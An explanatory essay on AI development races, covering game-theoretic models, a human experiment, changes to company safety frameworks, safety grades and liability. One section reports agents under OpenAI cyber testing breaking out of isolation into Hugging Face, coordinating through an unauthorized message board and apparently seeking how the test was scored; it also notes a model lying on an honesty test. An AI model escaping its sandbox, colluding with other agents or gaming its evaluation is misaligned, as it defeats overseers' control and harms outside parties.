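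Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that the risk can rise when the teams learn each other's capabilities. The most capable team then always wins, but it can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. If the second team is close behind, the leader has to give up nearly all its precautions to stay ahead. With two teams and the same values of *μ* and *e*, the risk rises from 50% to 67%.

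One proposed remedy is for companies to promise to give away a large part of any enormous profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added this promise to the model. Losing matters less if the winner keeps less, so the promise works like a reduction in enmity. For example, if two companies each pledge half, and value the donations as much as their own money, the 67% risk falls to 42%. In the two-company game, if the winner had to give 40 of its 100 to the loser, going fast against a cautious rival would bring 46.4 instead of 60.2, and both companies would choose caution. Bova and colleagues found that companies gain most from a windfall pledge when the race is most dangerous, although they must trust the winner to pay.

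Armstrong and colleagues made strong simplifications. In their model, each added unit of safety reduces a team's speed by the same amount, and only the winner's safety matters. Each team chooses its level of safety once, so it can't slow down in response to a rival slowing down.

### More companies, and less for each to spend

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, examine how companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in disaster but delays its arrival.

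When more companies divide a fixed pool of resources, they put a larger share of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Competition usually benefits customers, but here part of what each company spends on speed only cancels out what its rivals spend.

In the model, limiting companies' resources, for instance by restricting how much compute each may use, always delays AGI but can also make it more dangerous. A company with few resources still has to keep up with its rivals, so it cuts safety. With more resources, it might be able to invest in both safety and speed. This holds only while the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, giving each company more resources makes AGI more dangerous and also brings it sooner. A government that limits compute without knowing whether the number of companies is above or below that level could therefore make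 things worse. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work.

The critical level is also the point at which companies race for something they expect to do them more harm than good, because leaving the race would not protect them from the risk their rivals create. Suppose a company would lose 200 in a catastrophe, even if it stayed out of the race, and its rivals alone create a 20% risk of one. If it stays out, it expects to lose 40. If it joins, it raises the risk to 21% but gains a one-in-five chance at a prize of 100, which it gets only if there is no catastrophe. Its expected loss from catastrophe rises to 42 and its chance at the prize is worth 15.8, so it expects to lose 26.2. It therefore does better by joining, even though it would be best off if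 nobody raced.

*Strategic Preemption* reaches a similar result through different reasoning. In what it calls the "suicide region", competition forces companies to deploy as quickly as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect their timing, because a company that waits suffers just as much when a rival deploys.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a company binds itself to move more slowly and spend more on safety, and its rivals believe it, they slow down too and all of them may gain. In the two-company game, the rival would instead go fast and collect 60.2, but that game allows only two speeds, whereas their model lets companies slow down a little at a time. They also find that a cautious public project can make private developers more careful. They suggest that some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions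 in speed because a rule that binds everyone relieves a company of pressure it can't escape alone. This is plausible, but a company might also want regulation that keeps smaller rivals out, and the model provides no way to distinguish the two motives.

### When rivals can watch each other

Real developers can change their plans when they see what others do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models this with two companies that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it goes beyond that, a disaster may happen at any time, and the risk may grow as the company gets further ahead of safety knowledge. A disaster permanently ends both companies'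 profits.

The companies can either race or pace themselves. Pacing here means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does. What they choose depends on how dangerous racing is:

- **Low danger:** They race. Either company can go to full speed alone and do better than it would by pacing, whatever the other does, so no agreement to pace would last.
- **Medium danger:** They may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Both would be better off pacing, but a company that expects its rival to race will race too.
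- **High danger:** They can pace themselves without any agreement, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. A company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

In the medium case, a company's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one of the paper's examples, a company with a small lead is just at the limit of what is safe. If its rival is certain to race forever, the company earns 0.3396 for each unit of its present profit by slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing again, compared with 0.3448 by racing straight away. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep it racing. If the rival were willing to pace as well, the same slowdown would lead to lasting safety and higher profits for both.

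The boundaries between the cases depend on how fast safety advances and on how each company's progress affects profits. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Let *α* be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. Danger is low if the rate of disaster is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and high if it is above (1 − *g*)*α*. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and safety advancing at half of top speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 90% of top speed, the boundaries drop to 0.1 and 0.2. Companies are then willing to pace themselves at much lower levels of danger, because they give up less by doing so.

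This assumes that each company can see how far along the other is. In practice, developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and revealing it. If safety advances at half of top speed and the delay is six months, a company can secretly build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond, and keep that lead after the rival finds out. The length of the delay matters only at medium danger, where the companies can pace themselves only if it is short enough. At high danger they can pace themselves whatever the delay, and at low danger they never can. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who follow a company's internal research could shorten the delay.

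Two months earlier, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studied companies that cannot restart once they stop. In that model, too, slow or unreliable news about the rival can keep both companies racing until disaster. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning each company's confidence that the other is rational. When trust is low, the companies always race to disaster, but when it is high, two rational companies are unlikely to do so.

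In the September model, safety knowledge grows at the same rate whatever the companies do, so they can wait for it but can't speed it up by hiring safety researchers. The model is therefore more useful for explaining when companies would pause than how they would divide a budget. It probably also understates their willingness to pause, because it assumes they lose only their own profit in a disaster.

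### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) estimates how much rivalry speeds up a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the paper, three developers each choose how much of their compute to spend on making models more capable. If they race, the takeoff takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If a common rule sets the same share of compute for all three, at the level that is best for them together, the takeoff takes 69 months and the risk is 6%.

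Gan explains the difference with two forces, both present in the two-company game. One is the contest for the prize, in which a company that arrives earlier takes some of its rivals' chance of winning. This corresponds to the 17.2 that the fast company gained from its rival. The other is the shared hazard. A catastrophe hurts all three developers, but each counts only its own third of the danger it adds.

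He compares the two by how much a month's delay must lower the total hazard before a developer will accept it. The total hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole takeoff. Under a common rule, the developers together lose only a month's interest on their future profits, so they accept a delay that lowers the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A developer in the race counts only a third of the hazard, which raises the requirement by 0.5 points. Delaying also makes that developer less likely to win the prize, which adds another 7.5 points. A racing developer therefore refuses any delay that lowers the hazard by less than about 8.3 points, 33 times the reduction needed under the common rule.

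Gan then removes the forces to see how much the developers slow down. The takeoff length in the third row comes from applying his formula to the research share he reports.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
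| Each developer counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The share of the risk reduction that comes from removing the contest depends on what Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the risk under the common rule. If Gan removes the shared hazard first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same chance at the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

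The 18 months, the 75% risk and the number of companies are assumptions taken from an example scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half of their compute on capability research, and he adjusted how strongly the prize rewards speed until the developers in his model did so. The large role of the contest follows partly from this adjustment. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it depends on the same assumptions.

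The results depend on the assumed risk at full speed. If that risk is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap on average, less than the shared hazard does. If it is below about 11.8%, no reward for speed of any size makes the developers choose the research share that Gan assumed. Surveys of AI researchers have found typical estimates of 5% to 10%, although Gan argues that the risk should be higher in a takeoff at full speed than in general. A slower takeoff of 36 months, with 84 months under a common rule, gives similar results to the original.

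Delay helps in this model partly because Gan assumes that half of the usual progress in safety knowledge accumulates month by month without dedicated compute. If safety knowledge did not grow, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the developers down. The rule that produces the 69 months is extreme, since it leaves capability research with 0.06% of compute, which practically stops it. The version with at most a year's delay is easier to imagine, but it still leaves a 47% risk.

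If all three developers are made to raise the share of compute they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, they respond by putting the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. Gan's other way to stop the race is for every developer to publish its findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each would be advancing a shared frontier. He presents this as an ideal case because real companies publish late and selectively, and rivals abroad can read what they publish.

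### An experiment with people

These models describe what companies would do if they calculated well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a similar situation. They recruited participants online, put them in pairs and asked each to play a company developing a technology. Their analysis covers 338 people.

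In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points right away. If one player chose Unsafe and the other chose Safe, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player earned 0.6. Two Safe players earned 1 each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two shared them if they were tied.

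A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the pair's group. A winner who had chosen it in half of the rounds ran half that risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate task, to predict their choices. But people played Unsafe about equally often at 60% and 90%, and their risk attitudes did not significantly predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later.

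The rules may help to explain the first failure. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, against an opponent who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe gets 59 points. A player who plays Unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with only a ninth of the maximum risk. That player can expect about 103 points when the maximum risk is 60% and 99 when it is 90%. Some unsafe play is therefore very attractive at 60%, and only slightly less so at 90%.

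Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. A rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next one. When two players were level and one had just played Safe, that player's odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Players who started with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later.

The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player who was one step ahead had about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe than one who was level. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves (p = 0.11). The pattern was slightly reversed for players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent.

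The experiment cannot show that competition makes people less safe, because every participant had a rival and the prize was always the same, which leaves no comparison group. A version in which some people played alone or shared the prize equally could have tested this. The later patterns do not prove cause and effect either, because each move depends on everything both players did before. An accident also hurt only the player who took the risk, while the formal models are mostly about disasters that hurt everyone. Finally, the participants were playing a short online game, while a company has boards, lawyers and months to think.

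The finding about rivals' moves is still suggestive, and it fits other experiments in which people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma tend to copy their partner's last move. In a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played the same race, including versions with more than two players, and followed more extreme policies than people did.

### Where the models disagree

The models differ on whether more companies make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues mostly find that they do, and so do Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In Gan's scenario, the risk is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. But Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) finds that a race can be most dangerous with two rivals.

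In Polborn's earlier model, the risk of catastrophe depends only on the most reckless company. Once one company loosens its restrictions, the others can do the same without adding any danger, so all of them end up equally reckless. How reckless they become depends on how much a company gains by going slightly further than the rest. With *N* companies, that gain is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 for two companies and 0.16 for five. A small advantage is less likely to decide the winner among many companies, while a catastrophe remains nearly as bad for each, so adding companies reduces recklessness if they fear catastrophe more than they want to win. By Polborn's formula, two and three companies are equally reckless when winning and avoiding catastrophe matter equally, and three are more reckless when winning matters more.

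How breaking up the largest AI companies would affect safety depends on whether the danger comes from the single most reckless company or grows with each company that joins. One careless developer might be enough to produce an AI that escapes human control and destroys everything. Accidents and misuse probably become more common as more companies release powerful models.

Researchers also disagree about whether knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues find that it does, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it makes restraint easier. In Armstrong's model, teams choose only once, so they cannot respond to what they learn about each other's choices. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can speed up if a rival does, and this threat restrains both. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*,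 describe how information may ease the pressure in a race between states by revealing that rivals are far apart, or increase it by revealing that they are close together.

AI developers release models every few months and react to each other, which is closer to what Fudenberg and Koh describe. That could change near the end of a race, if one company were about to gain a lead that its rivals couldn't respond to. *Strategic Preemption* finds that when competitors check each other's research, the race slows during development but becomes less stable in this final stage.

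The models also differ on what one company can achieve by slowing down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect its rivals to slow down as well, but in Gan's scenario they do so only partly. If one of the three developers cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the safety that the rule would bring. Gan shows that the response depends on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving company keeps anyway. With three evenly matched developers, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is more than three times that amount, and by speeding up if it is less than three times. In Gan's scenario it is exactly three times, so the scenario is little help in judging which response is more likely.

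In the two-company game and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies become more careful as the danger grows. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a similar case for countries, which might pause out of self-interest if losing control of AI would harm them enough. In the suicide region, greater danger does not change what companies do. The difference is whether a company makes itself safer by holding back. Restraint removes much of the risk if the company is one of two developers that could cause a catastrophe, but very little if it believes that several others will reach that point within months whatever it does. In that case, it may as well try to win.

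Competition can also make companies too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds a race to the bottom when being first brings a large advantage, especially if the companies' technologies are similar. But it also finds that a company may hold back until a rival has tried out a risky product, so that it can learn from the result. Waiting only makes sense if the rival's accident would leave the other companies in business.

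## Where commercial pressure has weakened safety and where it has supported it

Safety in a real company consists of separate costs, and managers decide on most of them one at a time. Models of AI races instead treat safety as a single quantity that a company trades for speed.

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests of dangerous abilities every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports in its change log that a year later it had finished one round three days late, and that it extended the interval to six months to avoid hurried, lower-quality tests.

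Safety work also takes up staff time, including that of people whose main job is something else. Holden Karnofsky, who works on safety policy at Anthropic, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) the work needed to stop users from tricking Claude into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers built classifiers that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. Engineers had to fit these into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers had blocked, and worked with the partners that offer Claude on their own platforms.

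Some precautions use a lot of compute. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's new monitoring of its models has an overhead of about 20%. Adding 20% to Anthropic's whole compute and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026 would have cost about $1.8 billion. Monitoring probably covers only part of a developer's work, so the real cost is likely to be lower.

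A developer also loses sales when it delays a model or turns away a customer. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

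Dropping an expensive precaution does not always make a company less safe, because the company might spend the money on a better one. Karnofsky, for example, worries that Anthropic focused on a few measures against the theft of model weights and underinvested in ordinary security. But a company might also keep the money it saves.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them in a model. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and replaced its central promise in February 2026. The table compares version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) with version 3.0 (2026).

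| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | To carry out the company's own safety plans whatever rivals do; stricter measures are recommendations for the whole industry |
| If the safeguards are not ready | Use temporary measures; if those fail, withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of equally capable ones | Describe the risk in a public report and explain why the benefits justify it; delay only in certain situations |
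| If rivals are less careful | Anthropic may lower its requirements, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | Anthropic does not have to follow the industry recommendations |

Anthropic's old promise was less absolute than it sounded, because a footnote made an exception in case rivals were careless. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a paper by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, points out that the 2023 version allowed this only in an extreme emergency. According to the paper, Anthropic used to start from strict requirements that it could loosen if rivals were careless, but since the 2026 change it starts from looser ones that it will tighten if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

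In Version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it is well ahead of everyone in building a model that could greatly speed up research. It will then hold back until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards, in which case Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the case that most worries people who study races.

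Anthropic's main explanation is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as quoted by Futurism. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

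In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed the lack of government action and the difficulty of measuring danger, as well as competition from rivals. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Even a long laboratory trial that it supported gave ambiguous results. Some of the stricter safeguards might also be impossible for a single company to implement. The research institute RAND has concluded that no one can yet fully protect model weights against the most capable governments.

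Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he mainly wanted to correct design flaws. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason to underestimate its models. If it declared that one had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or pause, which could have been "extremely damaging to the company". He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result.

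This is unusually direct evidence that commercial consequences can weigh on a safety assessment. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the work of a junior researcher. It admitted that such conclusions were becoming harder to reach with confidence and were more subjective than it would like. The conclusion may well have been right, and Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. But outsiders had little way to check whether commercial pressure had affected the conclusion.

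The company probably would not have made this decision without competition. Karnofsky writes that slowing down might have been a good idea if the rest of the industry had been sure to do the same. Still, competition is a more respectable reason to give than money, and the company disclosed its IPO plans about three months later. No public evidence shows that the IPO influenced the policy, but the timing alone doesn't rule it out.

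It is harder to say whether the change made Anthropic less safe. Williams and Freund found that the company had not lowered any existing protection. It weakened its promises for more capable models, including a promise of security strong enough to keep foreign governments from stealing the weights. They were at first rather negative about the new policy but came to prefer an honest statement to a promise Anthropic would probably not have kept. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, since Anthropic went back on commitments others had relied on. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

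The difference may soon matter in practice, because Anthropic may be about to reach its threshold for dramatically faster AI research. Under the 2025 policy, crossing that threshold would have required security against theft by governments, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this within about two years without pausing or something close to it. Version 3.0 instead requires Anthropic to pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of its AI development, and publish a risk report that at least one outside expert reviews. Anthropic can meet these obligations without pausing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, is the fourth revision since version 3.0 and still has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors.

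### The same exception at other companies

OpenAI added an exception for careless rivals ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework rates a model High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. The full text of the *Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI may loosen its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

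OpenAI's reason is that a careless rival raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. This makes sense in a single case, since a company adds little risk by slightly relaxing its safeguards if another already gives dangerous help to anyone who asks. But the condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as the rival behaves worse, and every other developer can use the same reasoning. The last condition keeps OpenAI's safeguards stronger than the most careless developer's, though possibly not by much.

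Google's framework had a similar exception by 2025. It described certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they do much less for society if only some companies adopt them. Google has since tightened some rules. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, adds a section on governance. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls that section thin but finds the framework better overall, partly because it sets a higher security standard against insiders and well-funded criminals.

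The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) lists Meta with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. According to the index, some of the four made their pledges depend on competitors, but its summary does not identify which, so it does not establish Meta's reason. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same edition, partly because it had published a more detailed framework.

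Recent pressure does not fully explain these exceptions. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's original proposal already recommended an exception for when careful companies slow down and careless ones rush ahead. The designers expected from the beginning that competition would strain the frameworks.

### What happened when models were ready to ship

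A company can stop following its safety policy without changing it. Gallagher collected cases of this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such policies.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment when a model is rated High in any tracked area. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and the rule applied only to models that can also work alone for long periods. This reading has some support, because the rule appears in the framework's entry on long periods of autonomous work. But the rule's only stated condition is the High rating, and two outside critics found it unambiguous. Before the release, only OpenAI decided whether the rule applied.

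The same month, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework requires new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the Gemini 3 Pro evaluations covered the update, but later said Google had run additional ones. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which suggests that Deep Think had been running on an unannounced model.

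xAI is the clearest case of commercial pressure weakening safety. In August 2025 it adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a standard honesty test. One week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models.

These cases all happened around releases, when a delay costs a company the most, which is consistent with competition being the cause. But carelessness or honest disagreement about a badly written rule could also explain them. None of the cases shows what the companies would have done without rivals, and none is known to have caused harm.

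### Grades from an advocacy group

The *AI Safety Index* is the best-known attempt to compare AI companies on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine developers up to June 3, 2026, from published documents, test results and a questionnaire. It organized the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the results for the American companies.

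| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI systems far more capable than today's. Of the four foreign companies, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai got a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

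The grades depend on the reviewers, who chose their own weights. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long called for aggressive action and that its panel includes several prominent people who share its worries. Five of the nine companies answered the questionnaire. Mistral objected that the method penalizes open-weight models, whose users add their own safety controls.

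Some indicators also reward agreement with the institute. One records whether a company answered the questionnaire, and another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A very careful company could still decline to sign. The comparison over time is also imperfect because the institute added one indicator on military use and one on major incidents in 2026.

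The ranking is more convincing than the grades, because an expert who thinks the institute exaggerates the danger might give every company a higher grade and still put Anthropic above xAI. But the index mostly measures what companies publish and promise, so it is better evidence that pledges have weakened than that models have become more dangerous.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the outside world, but they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main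 aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, named the break-in as one of two signs of growing risk. The other was early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might deserve a Critical rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it would secure its research systems better and monitor its models' reasoning more widely, and that the new safeguards would guide the pace of development. On September 1, *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first of its kind. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as at release.

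California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI described its precautions in general terms in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They include keeping models in sandboxes, or sealed-off computer environments, during research.

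OpenAI does not dispute that its agents broke in. Whether it should have foreseen this is for a court to decide. The link to commercial pressure is even less well established. If the new monitoring adds 20% to the compute a task needs, a developer could save a good deal of money by going without it, but that motive does not show that OpenAI left its systems poorly guarded to save money or time. Its engineers may have believed that the isolation would hold. The agents were also taking a test of dangerous abilities, which a company in a hurry would be tempted to skip. The lawsuit may reveal internal messages about budgets and deadlines that could settle the matter.

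### When safety pays

One reason for optimism is that customers want reliable models. A bank that lets an AI agent handle its records will pay for one that doesn't leak them, invent figures or delete a database. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that can leave at short notice, so it should lose sales quickly if its models make mistakes. If buyers favor careful developers, competition makes models safer, just as it made cars more reliable.

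Anthropic's record fits this. It had the best safety grades and overtook OpenAI in revenue during 2026. Its app also rose to the top of Apple's App Store charts in the days after the company refused the Pentagon's terms, so a principled stand can attract consumers. Neither fact proves much about why people buy, since many business customers probably chose Claude because it wrote good code. Free downloads are also a small gain compared with the loss of a government customer.

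A more basic limit is that customers pay for the safety that protects them. A bank gains nothing when its supplier keeps a stranger from getting help with a biological weapon, and it loses a little whenever the classifier blocks one of its own employees by mistake. Some protections also make the product worse for honest users. Stored conversations can help a developer spot misuse, and in April 2026 Anthropic finished an internal study of how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. But Mowshowitz listed complaints about how long Anthropic keeps data among the possible reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter. The market therefore rewards reliability and security against ordinary theft, while protection against rare disasters that hit outsiders remains largely voluntary.

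Accidents cost developers money as well. After the break-in, OpenAI took on the extra monitoring and began rewriting its framework, and it now has to defend itself against California. Anthropic lost access to its market for a different reason. Days after the company released its model Fable 5 in June, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the model, citing national security. These penalties are substantial, and they give any executive who saw them a new reason to be careful. But OpenAI tightened its monitoring only after the break-in. Learning from accidents works well when the first ones are small, and the break-in was fairly small compared with what OpenAI now says Astra can do.

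### Liability and insurance

Liability is supposed to make companies try to prevent accidents. A developer that has to pay for all the harm it causes will take any precaution that costs less than the damage it prevents. Insurers can strengthen this incentive by charging careless companies higher premiums.

Legal liability promotes safety best when harm is moderate in size and easy to trace. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged, and a company can reduce the number of such cases by changing its product. Liability works much less well for a catastrophe, because no company can pay more than it has.

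Suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the chance of a disaster by *p*. The disaster would do harm *H*, and the company could pay at most *W*. The precaution is worth taking for society if

*c* < *p* × *H*

but it saves the company money only if

*c* < *p* × min(*H*, *W*)

A precaution that costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point prevents $10 billion of expected harm. But a company that could pay at most $100 billion in damages would save only $1 billion in expected damages, so on financial grounds it would skip the precaution. The precaution would be worth the money only to a company that could pay more than $200 billion. A high share price would add little to what a company could pay, because its shares would collapse after the disaster, just when it needed to sell them.

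Insurance has the same gap. An insurer that covers only the first $10 billion of losses pays the same amount whether a disaster costs $20 billion or $2 trillion, so its premium doesn't reflect the difference. Governments can require companies to carry more insurance or hold more capital, but there is a limit to how much they can require.

Courts also need proof of who caused the harm. Investigators could trace the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents, but it may be impossible to show which of several models helped somebody make a pathogen. A lawsuit can take years, while a model may earn most of its revenue in a single year. Fines under the new state safety laws are small compared with that revenue. Gallagher notes that California's law caps them at $1 million per violation.

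Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts who should deal with the risks of AI and who would suffer from them. The experts gave most of the responsibility to developers and governments, and judged users and the general public most exposed. They also rated competition between developers as one of the most severe of 24 risks, and gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nothing changes. These figures are opinions and cannot be checked against past catastrophes. The experts gave lower estimates for a world with practical countermeasures, where they no longer put the risk from competition above 10%.

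### A race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that a careful company can improve the whole industry by staying at the frontier of AI development. If it shows that a precaution is affordable, customers, employees and governments press its rivals to adopt it too. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", and it is the company's best answer to people who ask why it builds dangerous technology.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's within months of Anthropic publishing the first one, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed. Like Anthropic, some developers also use classifiers to guard against biological weapons. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made Claude so hard to trick without a public goal to meet. Several governments now require frameworks by law, and Karnofsky has noticed that officials are much more willing to require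 what companies already do than something no one has tried.

Diplomacy deserves part of the credit, along with imitation, because the major American developers promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would maintain such frameworks. The copies also vary in substance. According to Gallagher, xAI's first draft was mostly placeholders, and the complete version came six months after xAI's own deadline.

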